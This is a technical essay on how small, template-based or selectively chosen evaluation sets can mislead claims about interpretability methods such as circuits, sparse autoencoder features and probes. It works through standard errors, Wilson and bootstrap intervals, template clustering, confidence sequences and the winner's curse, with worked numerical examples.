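# How Small and Convenient Evaluation Sets Mislead Claims About Interpretability Methods

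## How interpretability methods are scored, and on which examples

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain how a neural network arrives at its outputs. Engineers write the procedure by which a network learns, but learning produces a mass of numerical weights that nobody wrote and nobody can read directly. Mechanistic interpretability looks inside the network for parts that do a recognisable job, or patterns of activity that represent a recognisable concept. Much of the interest comes from AI safety, where researchers hope that knowing the mechanism will let them predict and control a model better than watching its outputs does, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

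To test such an explanation, researchers run the model on a set of examples, measure how well the explanation fits what the model does, and report a score. The score depends on the examples as well as the explanation, and the examples are often few, simple, or favourable to the method.

Most of this work concerns language models. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer turns lists of numbers, called activations, into new lists. Within a layer, attention heads move information between token positions, and small sub-networks process each position separately. Finally, the model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit. A token with a higher logit is more probable.

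### A circuit, an ablation and a score

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that a researcher claims carries out a given behaviour. One of the most studied is the circuit proposed for indirect object identification (IOI). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) had GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads, complete sentences of one type, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the correct next word is "Mary". They proposed a circuit of 26 heads that works in roughly three steps: some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from "John", and a last group copies the remaining name.

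To test the proposal, researchers ablate everything outside it. Ablation means replacing a component's activation with a value that carries less information, then letting the rest of the model run. Zero is the simplest replacement, but it is arbitrary, and later layers may rely on a component's average output as a kind of constant. Wang and colleagues therefore used the component's average over a set of reference prompts that keep the sentence but use three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". This average preserves information about the grammar but not about which name is repeated. An average over ordinary IOI prompts would have kept the information that a name occurs twice, since every one of them repeats a name. Researchers can also replace the activation with the value the same component took on a single other prompt, which is called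 activation patching.

In an example with invented numbers, the untouched model gives "Mary" a logit 4.0 higher than "John" on the Mary prompt, which makes "Mary" about 55 times as probable (e to the power 4). We then replace the output of every head outside the circuit with that head's average output and let the circuit's own heads compute as usual. The logit difference is now 3.4.

Faithfulness is how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's outputs when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Wang and colleagues express it as the gap between model and circuit, in this case 0.6. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide one by the other, which gives 3.4 / 4.0 = 0.85. A third version, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, adopt for a benchmark of such methods, first subtracts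 what a model with every component ablated would score:

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

If the fully ablated model still showed a difference of 0.4, the change in convention alone would give the same circuit a faithfulness of 3.0 / 3.6, or 0.83.

Published scores cover many prompts, and researchers usually average the logit differences before comparing the circuit with the model. The 87% that Wang and colleagues report for their circuit comes from such averages. Suppose the example had a second prompt, on which the model scores 2.0 and the circuit 2.6. Both averages would be 3.0 and faithfulness would be a perfect 1, although the circuit is off by 0.6 on each prompt. The mix of prompts alone can change the score substantially.

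### Features, explanations and probes

A feature is a direction or unit in a model's activations that researchers take to represent a concept. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that approximates the model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In the notation of *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), the SAE turns an activation vector x into a longer vector z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), most of whose entries are zero, and then reconstructs x as x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec. Training penalises differences between x̂ and x, and also penalises z for having many nonzero entries.

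Researchers hope that each dictionary entry corresponds to something the model represents, but they can only check this indirectly. They can replace x with x̂ in the model and measure how much of its ability to predict text remains, on a scale where 0 is the model with that activation ablated and 1 is the unmodified model. They can also train a classifier whose only inputs are a few entries of z to recognise, for example, the language of a text or a person's profession. *SAEBench* (2025) includes eight such measures, on the grounds that tuning an SAE for one can make it worse on another.

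A feature explanation is a short description of what makes a feature or neuron active. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 write the descriptions. Usually, one language model writes the description from excerpts that activate the feature. A second model uses only this description to predict how active the feature will be on each token of a test excerpt, and the score measures how well the predictions track the true activations. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) describes a simpler variant in which the second model only has to distinguish excerpts that activate the feature from excerpts that don't.

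A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect a property of the input. They score it by its accuracy, or a similar measure, on labelled examples. A high score supports the claim that the activations contain information about the property, but people often want to claim that the model also uses that information. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a probe that predicts when a model will refuse a request. The probe shows that refusal can be read from a layer's activations, but it does not show whether that layer produces the refusal. Testing the probe on more or better texts would not answer that question; researchers would have to intervene on the layer. Feature explanations have the same limit, because a description can predict perfectly when a feature is active without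 showing what the feature does in the computation.

### Evaluation sets and convenience sets

Other faults come from the examples. The target population is all the inputs that a claim covers. For IOI, that might be every English sentence in which the context determines who receives something. The evaluation set is the examples on which researchers score the method, circuit, feature or probe.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, put the relation between the two in symbols. Let S(e, x, x′) be the change in the model's output on prompt x when component e takes the value it would have had on an altered prompt x′. The quantity of interest is the average over the whole population of such pairs,

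μ(e) = E[S(e, x, x′)],

and what researchers compute is the average over the n pairs they have. The altered prompts belong to the sample as much as the originals do. A different rule for altering them gives a different μ(e), even if the original prompts stay the same.

A held-out set consists of examples that were not used to build a method or to choose among its versions. For example, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) draws the excerpts for writing feature explanations and the excerpts for testing them from separate articles. This guards against a method that has only adapted to its own test, but a held-out set can still be narrow. Testing on a thousand new IOI sentences made from the same templates would not show whether a method works on other kinds of sentences.

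A convenience set is an evaluation set that researchers chose because it is easy to build or score, whether or not it represents the inputs the claim is about. The term follows convenience sampling in statistics, which *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies to tests of language models. The paper treats test items as "effectively a sample from a much larger conceptual set" and gives the example of arithmetic problems from an exam that bans calculators. Such problems use numbers chosen to be easy to work with by hand, so a model's score on them is a poor guide to how it handles large numbers.

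In circuit research, the typical convenience set consists of prompts generated from templates. Wang and colleagues wrote 15 sentence frames and filled them from a list of 100 first names and short lists of places and objects. The names alone can fill the two roles in 9,900 ways, so the frames yield 148,500 sentences before the places and objects vary. But these sentences have only 15 structures, or 30 if swapping the order of the two names counts as a new structure. Nainani and colleagues observe that researchers typically analyse a circuit only in the prompt format from which they extracted it.

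Researchers often filter the templated prompts further, keeping only those the model answers correctly. This is sensible, because a mechanism for doing a task is hard to study where the model fails at it. But the resulting claim covers only the model's successes, and readers may take it to cover the whole task.

The easy choice of examples for evaluating a feature is the text on which it is most active. Feature explanations and probes are also often evaluated on short texts. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses examples that each consist of one token with at most 32 tokens before it. The text may also all come from one domain, such as news or fiction, because that corpus was at hand.

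### The case for small, clean sets

Researchers use matched prompts mainly because they can change one thing at a time, which ordinary text almost never allows. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" identifies the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, while patching from the Italian version of the sentence identifies the parts that track the language. If the two prompts differed in landmark, language and length all at once, researchers couldn't tell which difference the patched component was carrying.

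Templates also make the ablation possible. Averaging a head's activation at the fifth token requires that token to play the same grammatical role in every sentence, which it doesn't in natural text. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged within one template at a time and used only single-token names and nouns, so that positions would line up.

Scoring is also easier. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives three reasons for using IOI: the answer is one token, the prompts vary along controlled dimensions, and earlier work on the same task allows comparison. Each new study on IOI adds to that earlier work, which makes IOI a more attractive choice for the next study.

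Testing every connection exactly also requires many runs of the model, two per connection per prompt by Méloux and colleagues' count. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 connections at the level of detail used in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023), so a hundred prompts would take 6.4 million runs, on a model that is tiny by current standards. Faster approximations exist, but they can add errors. For features, the difficulty is finding text that activates them. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* notes that neurons are seldom active on random text, so a random sample may contain almost nothing to explain.

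The best argument for narrow prompt sets is probably scientific. Conmy and colleagues note that a sharply defined behaviour gives a circuit one can interpret, whereas a vague behaviour gives a mix of several circuits. In 2023 they judged it intractable to explain a language model on its whole training distribution. Wang and colleagues compare their narrow case to model organisms such as the fruit fly, which biologists study closely because some of what they learn will hold for other animals. Separate work is needed to find out how much will hold, and for which animals. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow prompt sets for exploring and wide ones, which vary everything the hypothesis mentions, for confirming it.

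### Three kinds of claim

Whether a convenience set is good enough depends on what researchers want to conclude from it.

An existence claim holds that a mechanism occurs on some inputs, so one prompt can be enough to support it. If ablating a group of heads removes the model's preference for "Mary" over "John", and ablating the same number of randomly chosen heads leaves it unchanged, then that group matters on that prompt. A small, clean set works well for this purpose, and more variety might only make the result harder to interpret.

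A typicality claim holds that the mechanism is how the model usually does the thing, across a population of inputs. "GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects by removing the repeated name" is a typicality claim, though it reads like a plain description. Testing such a claim requires examples that represent the population. An average effect is weak evidence, because a large effect on a minority of inputs can produce a fairly high average. Barez and colleagues propose also reporting coverage, the share of inputs on which the ablation has more than some minimum effect. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, borrows the terms "idiographic" for work that characterises a single case and "nomothetic" for work that seeks general statements. Trott is mainly concerned with generalising from one model to others, but generalising from a few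 prompts to all prompts raises the same problem.

A comparative claim holds that method A is better than method B. Both methods should be tested on the same examples, neither should have had its settings tuned on them, and the gap between the scores has to be larger than the difference that a new draw of examples could produce. A set that is too easy for both methods may inflate both scores and still rank them correctly, so in this respect a comparative claim is easier to support than a claim about typical performance. The ranking is unreliable when the set suits one method better than the other, for example when A works well on short template sentences and B on long natural ones. Barez and colleagues list this among the field's current problems, noting that papers often show a method on chosen examples, on a narrow distribution, or on capabilities where it happens to do well.

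An evaluation set can mislead about any of these claims in three ways. First, a small sample can, by chance, score well above or below the population it came from. Second, selection inflates a score when researchers use the same examples to pick the best circuit, feature or probe and to report how good it is. Third, unrepresentative sampling leaves out whole kinds of input, and adding more examples of the kinds already present makes the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

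## How far a score from few examples can be wrong by chance

Suppose a probe classifies 18 of 20 texts correctly, a score of 90%. Another 20 texts from the same source would probably have given a different score. If the texts were drawn at random from the target population, standard formulas can estimate how far the sample score is likely to be from the score on the whole population.

### The standard error

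Let θ be the probe's true success rate, the share of the population that it classifies correctly. Give each text a score Y of 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The average of Y over the population is θ. Since 0 and 1 are their own squares, the average of Y² is also θ, so the variance of Y is θ − θ², or θ(1 − θ). Variances of independent draws add up, so the number of successes in n texts has variance nθ(1 − θ). Dividing that number by n gives the observed success rate and divides the variance by n². The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between the observed and the true rate:

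SE = √(θ(1 − θ) / n)

Researchers don't know θ, so they estimate the standard error using the observed rate p. For 18 successes in 20, the estimate is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 20) = 0.067, or 6.7 percentage points.

Many interpretability scores are averages of other numbers, such as logit differences. The same argument gives SE = s / √n, where s is the standard deviation of the numbers being averaged. Halving the standard error takes four times as many examples.

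*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the standard error with every score. It treats a test's questions as a sample from a larger, unseen population and separates two sources of chance error, the choice of questions and the randomness in the model's answers. Circuit scores mostly avoid the second source because researchers read the logits directly, and a network gives the same logits every time for the same prompt and ablation. Scores for feature explanations can have both kinds of error when another language model samples its predictions. Averaging several predictions for each excerpt reduces the error from sampling the predictions, but not the error from the choice of excerpts.

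### Where the usual interval fails

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The usual procedure treats the score as approximately normally distributed, which the central limit theorem justifies for an average of many independent draws. About 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre, so the interval is p ± 1.96 SE. For 18 successes in 20, it runs from 76.9% to 103.1%, even though a probe's accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

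The Wilson interval avoids this by computing the standard error from each candidate θ instead of from p. It keeps every θ that satisfies

(p − θ)² ≤ z² θ(1 − θ) / n, with z = 1.96.

This is a quadratic inequality in θ, and its two end points are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

For 18 successes in 20, the Wilson interval runs from about 70% to 97%. If the true rate were 70%, the standard error would be 10.2 points, and an observed 90% would be just under 1.96 standard errors above the true rate. The interval extends about 20 points below the observed rate but only about 7 above it, because a rate can't exceed 100%. The Wilson and normal intervals differ most after a perfect score. With 20 successes in 20, the normal interval has zero width, while the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%.

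Both faults of the normal interval occur with real data. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) computed intervals for language models on a 20-question test by the software company LangChain, in which a model spells out strings using 26 tools, one for each letter. Some intervals extended beyond the possible range, and others had zero width. By their formula, the upper end of the interval on a 20-question test is above 100% whenever a model gets 17, 18 or 19 questions right.

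Bowyer and colleagues also simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions and counted how often each kind of interval contained the known true rate. At 100 questions, the normal 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. Wilson and Bayesian intervals both came close to 95%, even on the smaller tests. The Bayesian method starts by treating all rates as equally likely and then updates on the results. For 18 in 20, it also gives about 70% to 97%. The main simulation favors the Bayesian method because it draws the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. In simulations with other distributions, the Bayesian interval generally still did no worse than the normal one.

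They advise against using the normal approximation with fewer than a few hundred examples. They deliberately set no exact limit, because the number needed depends on the data. Miller recommends the approximation for tests with many questions, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest.

Researchers can use the bootstrap for scores that are neither proportions nor plain averages, such as faithfulness, which is often a ratio of two averages. They draw many new samples of prompts, with replacement, from the prompts they have, recompute the score for each sample, and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. When they redraw a prompt, they need to keep the model's and the circuit's scores on it together. But the bootstrap cannot make up for a lack of data. If all 20 examples are successes, every new sample will be all successes too, and the interval again has no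 width. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals, like normal ones, were too narrow on small sets.

### Comparing two methods on the same examples

When researchers compare two circuits, some prompts are usually hard for both. If they test each circuit on its own set of prompts, one may win because its set was easier. Testing both on the same prompts removes much of this noise. The variance of the difference between scores A and B on a prompt is

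Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B),

where the covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive if the two circuits tend to do well on the same prompts. If both have standard deviation s and their scores have correlation r, this comes to 2s²(1 − r). With separate sets of prompts it would be 2s². A paired comparison therefore needs only 1 − r times as many prompts per circuit for the same precision.

In an invented example, circuit A recovers 90% of the model's behaviour on average and circuit B recovers 87%, each with a standard deviation of 15 points. If each circuit is tested on a separate set of 100 prompts, the standard error of the gap is 2.1 points, so a 3-point gap could easily be chance. Testing both circuits on the same 100 prompts, with a correlation of 0.8 between their scores, reduces the standard error to 0.95 points, less than a third of the gap. Separate sets would need 500 prompts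 per circuit to reach the same standard error.

HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) reports that, for a model that solves half of them, an unpaired comparison needs a gap of about 11 points to be significant at the 5% level. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and averaging over repeated answers as well reduces it to between 2 and 4.

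Researchers can also work out beforehand how many examples a comparison needs. Miller's formula, for scores without answer noise, is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² ω² / δ²,

where δ is the smallest gap worth detecting and ω² is the variance of the paired difference. The constants correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. With δ at 3 points and ω² at 1/9, Miller gets 969 questions. However, the 1/9 seems to be a slip. Miller assumes two sets of scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5. Each then has variance 1/12 and their covariance is 1/24, so ω² = 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 = 1/12. Pairing halves the variance here, where Miller has it falling by a third, and 727 questions are enough.

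*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a Python library that makes these calculations easy. It takes a table with one row per example and returns Wilson or bootstrap intervals, paired tests and sample sizes. Readers cannot do a paired comparison if a paper reports only averages, which is all Chandrahas had for nine language models on MMLU, a set of 14,042 exam questions. After a correction for the 36 possible comparisons, 3 of the 8 gaps between neighbours in the ranking could have been chance, and these were between 0.8 and 1.3 points. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) examined 40 pairs of models on another leaderboard and found that 11 pairs had too few questions for a paired test to resolve the difference reliably. If thousands of questions cannot show whether a one-point gap between models is real, a hundred prompts are unlikely to do so for circuits, unless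 the circuits' scores are very closely correlated.

### Many prompts from few templates

The formulas so far assume independent examples. Prompts from one template are rarely independent, because a circuit that fails on one sentence of a certain form will probably fail on others of that form.

Let m be the number of prompts per template, and let the intraclass correlation (ICC) be the correlation between the scores of two prompts from the same template. At an ICC of 0 the template makes no difference, and at 1 all prompts from a template get the same score. The sum of m scores from one template has m variances of s² and m(m − 1) covariances of ICC × s². Dividing by m² gives the variance of their average:

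(s² / m) × (1 + (m − 1) × ICC)

The second factor, the design effect, is how many times larger the variance is because prompts share templates. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the number of independent prompts that would be equally informative.

Suppose researchers generate 1,000 prompts from 15 templates, the number of templates Wang and colleagues used for IOI, and the ICC is 0.2. Then m is about 67, the design effect is 14.1, and the 1,000 prompts provide about as much information as 71 independent ones. For a success rate of 90%, the margin of error grows from ±1.9 to ±7.0 points. Generating 10,000 prompts from the same templates would hardly help, because the effective number of prompts cannot exceed 15 / 0.2 = 75. Spreading the original 1,000 over 30 templates would raise the effective number to 134.

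Even that may be generous for IOI, because its templates are not fully independent. In Wang and colleagues' list, two templates differ only in whether the pair "were working at" or "were commuting to" a place, and several others end in the same clause about giving an object.

The ICC of 0.2 is an assumption, and measured values from tests of language models vary widely. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of industrial maintenance advice, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule and an ICC of about 0.90. Its questions give only about as much information as 130 independent ones, which widens the margin of error from ±1.2 to ±7.5 points. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) found a much lower typical ICC, about 0.04, for programming tasks from the same code repository.

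Qiu also measured the effect directly on GSM-Symbolic, which creates variants of school maths problems from templates, much as researchers create IOI prompts. The ICC was about 0.74. Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems from different numbers of templates and recorded how much a small maths model's score varied between draws.

| Templates × problems per template | Standard deviation of the score (points) | Normal 95% intervals containing the true score | Same, with a bootstrap over whole templates |
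|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 | 51% | 85% |

With ten templates, an interval that ignores them contains the true value about half the time. The last column shows a common remedy, redrawing whole templates instead of single problems. This helps a lot, but ten templates are too few to show reliably how much templates differ. Qiu instead estimates the ICC from other data, such as earlier results on the same benchmark, and multiplies the interval's width by the square root of the design effect.

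The effect of the templates also depends on what the claim covers. Qiu's full formula multiplies the variance between templates by 1 − t/T, where t is the number of templates in the set and T the number in the population. If a claim covers only the 15 IOI templates and the set includes all of them in fixed proportions, this factor is zero, and the 1,000 prompts are worth slightly more than 1,000 independent draws. If the claim covers English sentences of this general kind, T is huge, the factor is close to 1, and the same prompts are worth about 71 independent draws.

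### Planning without knowing the spread

Before an experiment, researchers often don't know how much the scores will vary. Hoeffding's inequality provides a sample size that works for any independent scores between 0 and 1. To get within ε of the true average with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to run

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

tests. For ±5 points at 95% confidence, this is ln(40) / 0.005, or 738 tests. For ±1 point it is 18,445.

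These numbers are high because they allow for the worst case, in which every score is either 0 or 1. If the standard deviation were known to be 0.1, the normal approximation would require only 16 tests to reach ±5 points. Like the Wilson interval, Hoeffding's formula assumes that researchers fixed n in advance and did not use the same examples to pick the best of many circuits.

### An interval that researchers can keep checking

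Researchers often check the results after 100 tests, run 100 more if the results are unclear, and stop when they look good. Each check is another chance for an ordinary 95% interval to miss the true score, so the total risk of error exceeds 5%.

A confidence sequence solves this problem. It gives an interval for each sample size, and with 95% probability all of the intervals contain the true value, so researchers can stop testing whenever they like. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends confidence sequences for evaluators who want to check the uncertainty after each query. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) reports that stopping early saved 80% of the computing on a leaderboard of vision-language models, allowing an interval 2.5 points wide.

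Asiaee (2026) adapts the method to interpretability in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*. The researcher first declares the population of inputs and interventions (for example, which activations to replace and with what), and then defines a score between 0 and 1 for a single test. Next, the researcher draws tests at random, updates the interval after each one, and stops once the whole interval lies above a chosen threshold. Asiaee calls this certifying the claim.

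The simplest version divides the permitted 5% risk, δ, among all possible sample sizes. The share for sample size n is δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²), and these shares add up to δ because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6. Replacing δ with δₙ in Hoeffding's formula then gives the interval at size n. Allowing for a look at the score after every test widens the margin, which after 738 tests is ±10.9 points instead of ±5.

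A second version uses bets and gives a narrower interval when scores vary little. For each candidate average c, it starts with one unit of imaginary capital and multiplies it after every test by 1 + λ(Y − c), where Y is the new score and the stake λ depends only on earlier scores. If c is the true average, the bets are fair, and the capital has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units. The 95% interval therefore excludes every candidate whose capital reaches 20. Asiaee caps the stake at one half. If scores stay close to 0.964, each test multiplies the capital for the candidate 0.90 by up to 1.032, and at that rate it takes about 95 tests to reach 20 and exclude 0.90.

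Asiaee tried both versions on a small network that recognises handwritten MNIST digits, and on IOI circuits in GPT-2 small. The digit experiments compare the full network with reduced versions that keep 256 of the 512 units in one layer. Each test replaces the values of some retained units with their values on another image, then checks whether the full and reduced networks still predict the same digit. The IOI experiments run the model on a corrupted prompt but restore the circuit's activations from the clean prompt. The score is the share of the lost logit difference that this recovers, clipped to between 0 and 1.

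| What the test evaluates | Average score | Tests to certify 90%, Hoeffding | Tests to certify 90%, betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: drop the units that vary least | 0.990 | 1,141 | 64 |
| Digits: merge units | 0.984 | 1,219 | 93 |
| Digits: drop units at random | 0.954 | 3,549 | 249 |
| IOI: circuit of 3 heads | 0.964 | more than 2,000 | 110 |
| IOI: circuit of 13 heads | 0.972 | 1,875 | 102 |

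The betting version needs far fewer tests without accepting a higher risk of error. Asiaee simulated a researcher who checks the interval after every ten tests and stops as soon as it excludes a value chosen in advance. Over 500 runs, the 95% betting intervals still contained the true value 96.6% of the time.

The digit results also show that a certificate can mean little. Dropping half the units at random passes the 90% threshold, so passing hardly separates a good simplification from an arbitrary one. These tests were mild, as each unit had only a 10% probability of being replaced. When Asiaee raised that probability to 50%, the best score fell to 0.689 and no reduced network passed. The choice of intervention changed the result far more than random variation did.

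The IOI certificate concerns only an average, and an average of 90% is compatible with complete failure on one prompt in ten. Certifying a higher threshold also takes more tests. A threshold of 95% takes 840 tests for the three-head circuit and 357 for the 13-head one, because their averages are only slightly above 95%.

Asiaee's method also lets researchers concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail. They give less weight to the interventions they oversample, so that the average still reflects the declared population. In the experiments, this targeting did not reduce the number of tests needed. Even to show that a reduced network scored below 70%, the best targeted method took a median of 118 tests, compared with 88 for plain random sampling.

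### When a few examples are enough

The number of examples an evaluation needs depends on how much the scores vary compared with the precision the claim requires. For a margin ε, it is roughly (1.96 s / ε)². A small evaluation set is therefore not a fault in itself, though critics sometimes treat it as one. Suppose that ablating a group of heads lowers the logit difference by 3.0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.0 across ten independent prompts. The effect is more than nine times the standard error of 0.32, so chance is a poor explanation for it.

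Some published circuits seem stable with a modest number of examples. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) extracted a circuit from the language model Llama-3-8B using 200 examples and got nearly the same components as with 1,000, apart from a few changes in their order. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) tested whether one IOI head's effect on another holds when the rest of the circuit changes. The effect changed by a median of 2.62% of its typical size, and a replication on 24 new prompts met preset size criteria in all eight templates.

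Wang draws a parallel between existence claims and benchmarks, arguing that nobody would object to a sample of one if a model solved an important open problem, because it would be so unlikely to succeed by luck. Wang adds that the ordinary standards apply again once such successes are no longer surprising.

Low variation in a small sample can be misleading, however, because the sample may miss rare failures. If a circuit fails completely on 5% of prompts, 20 random prompts will include no failure 36% of the time. The scores will then look uniform, and a margin of error computed from their standard deviation will be too small. Hoeffding and betting intervals are more reliable here because their guarantees don't depend on the sample's standard deviation being accurate.

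All of these guarantees apply only to the population that researchers sampled. The replication succeeded on all eight templates. If the claim is only about those templates, the replication covers all of them. If the claim is about a larger population of sentence forms, and the templates were a random draw from it, the Wilson interval for the share of forms that would pass runs from 68% to 100%. If they were not a random draw, no interval accounts for how they differ from that population. Suppose a circuit recovers 95% of the model's behaviour on template sentences and 70% on other sentences, which make up half the target population. The true average is 82.5%, but testing more template sentences will bring the estimate closer to 95%.

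## How picking the best result on a small set inflates it

The intervals so far assume that researchers settle on a circuit before they score it. But they often build several, score them all and report the best. The reported score is then too high on average, even if each score is an unbiased estimate. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be whoever most overestimated the item's value.

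### The best of twenty circuits

Suppose researchers build 20 circuits that each agree with the full model on exactly 80% of the target population. They score each circuit on its own random sample of 50 prompts, so the errors are independent and each score has a standard error of 5.7 points. A single circuit has a 4.8% chance of scoring 90% or more. The chance that all 20 score below 90% is 0.952²⁰, or 37%, so the chance that at least one reaches 90% is 63%. The expected best score is 89.9%, although every circuit's true agreement is 80%.

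Adding a confidence interval doesn't solve the problem. In 31% of such contests, the winner agrees with the model on at least 46 of 50 prompts, which puts its entire 95% Wilson interval above the true agreement rate of 80%. For a circuit chosen in advance, this happens less than 2% of the time.

In general, if K candidates have the same true score θ and independent, roughly normal errors, then

expected best score ≈ θ + κ_K × SE,

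where κ_K is the average value of the largest of K draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.16 for 5 candidates, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. With θ at 80%, the best score exceeds the truth by these amounts, in points:

| Candidates | 50 prompts | 200 prompts | 800 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.6 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 10.6 | 5.3 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 14.2 | 7.1 | 3.5 |

The normal approximation slightly overestimates the excess for 50 prompts, where the exact value for 20 circuits is 9.9 points. Halving the excess takes four times as many prompts. Adding circuits has a smaller effect, since going from 20 to 100 increases the excess by only about a third.

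Researchers usually score all their circuits on the same prompts, which reduces the excess for the same reason that it makes a paired comparison more precise. If the errors of any two circuits have correlation r, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − r). At r = 0.8, it falls from 10.6 points to 4.7.

Real candidates also differ in quality, so the winner is usually better than average. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives a formula for separating quality from luck. If s is the standard deviation of the candidates' true scores and e is that of the errors they don't share, then on average s² / (s² + e²) of the winner's lead over the average candidate is real and the rest is luck. If s and e are both 5.7 points, the best of 20 leads by about 15 points, half of it real. Choosing the top scorer is therefore sensible, but reporting the score used to choose it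 is a mistake.

### Where selection enters interpretability work

A circuit or probe study involves many choices that researchers can make after seeing a score. With 12 layers, 5 thresholds, 3 kinds of ablation and 5 random seeds, there are 900 versions of one analysis. Many would give nearly the same score, so they amount to far fewer than 900 independent candidates. But trying a few options at each step and keeping the best is enough to inflate the result.

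*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows this effect for the choice of layer. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to photographs in a dead salmon. The paper runs 300 sentences from film reviews through BERT, a language model, with random weights in place of trained ones. It then tests many directions in every layer for a correlation with the reviews' sentiment. Several pass the usual 5% test, as one in twenty should by luck. Correcting for the number of tests should remove these findings. But a probe trained on the same random network also predicts sentiment better than chance, and the correction wouldn't fix that. The probe can do this because untrained activations still carry information about the words in the text.

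Most circuit searches drop components whose effect falls below a cutoff, and *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) notes that the resulting circuit can depend heavily on that cutoff and on the performance measure. The choice of ablation can also change a conclusion. In *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), pruned image models had larger circuits than unpruned ones under mean ablation. When the researchers instead substituted activations from other images, the difference remained for a model with 70% of its weights removed but was no longer clear for one with 90% removed. Scores also depend on whether a test keeps only the connections the search identified or every outgoing connection of the chosen components. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), most studies keep every outgoing connection, which can make a circuit look better than it is.

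Sometimes the selection is explicit, as in *Query Circuits* (2025), where choosing the best of N candidate circuits is part of the search method. Selection is harder to see when researchers try a method on six tasks and report only the four where it worked, or print only the clearest of fifty feature explanations.

Researchers can avoid some of this inflation by choosing settings in advance. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) decided in advance which sparsity level it would use to extract its circuit graphs, and trained three seeds at every level.

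### A search that fits its own prompts

Pruning methods consider far more than 20 candidates. They attach an on/off switch to each component, and an optimiser adjusts the switches until the model can do the task with few components on. With about 32,000 connections, GPT-2 small has about 2 to the power 32,000 possible circuits. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) ran a second search with a penalty for reusing connections from the first. The two searches produced IOI circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 connections that share only 96, and both circuits rank the correct name higher on every prompt. Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that the model contains many mechanisms for the task. The search may instead assemble circuits that the full model never uses in that form, and testing on more IOI prompts of the same kind would not show which explanation is right.

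Such a search can succeed even in a network that has not learned the task. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) reports a subnetwork of an untrained image classifier that matches the accuracy of a smaller, trained one. *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar result for translation, where a subnetwork with pretrained word embeddings reached 98% of a small trained model's score on one benchmark. In both cases, the optimiser learned the task by choosing which random weights to keep.

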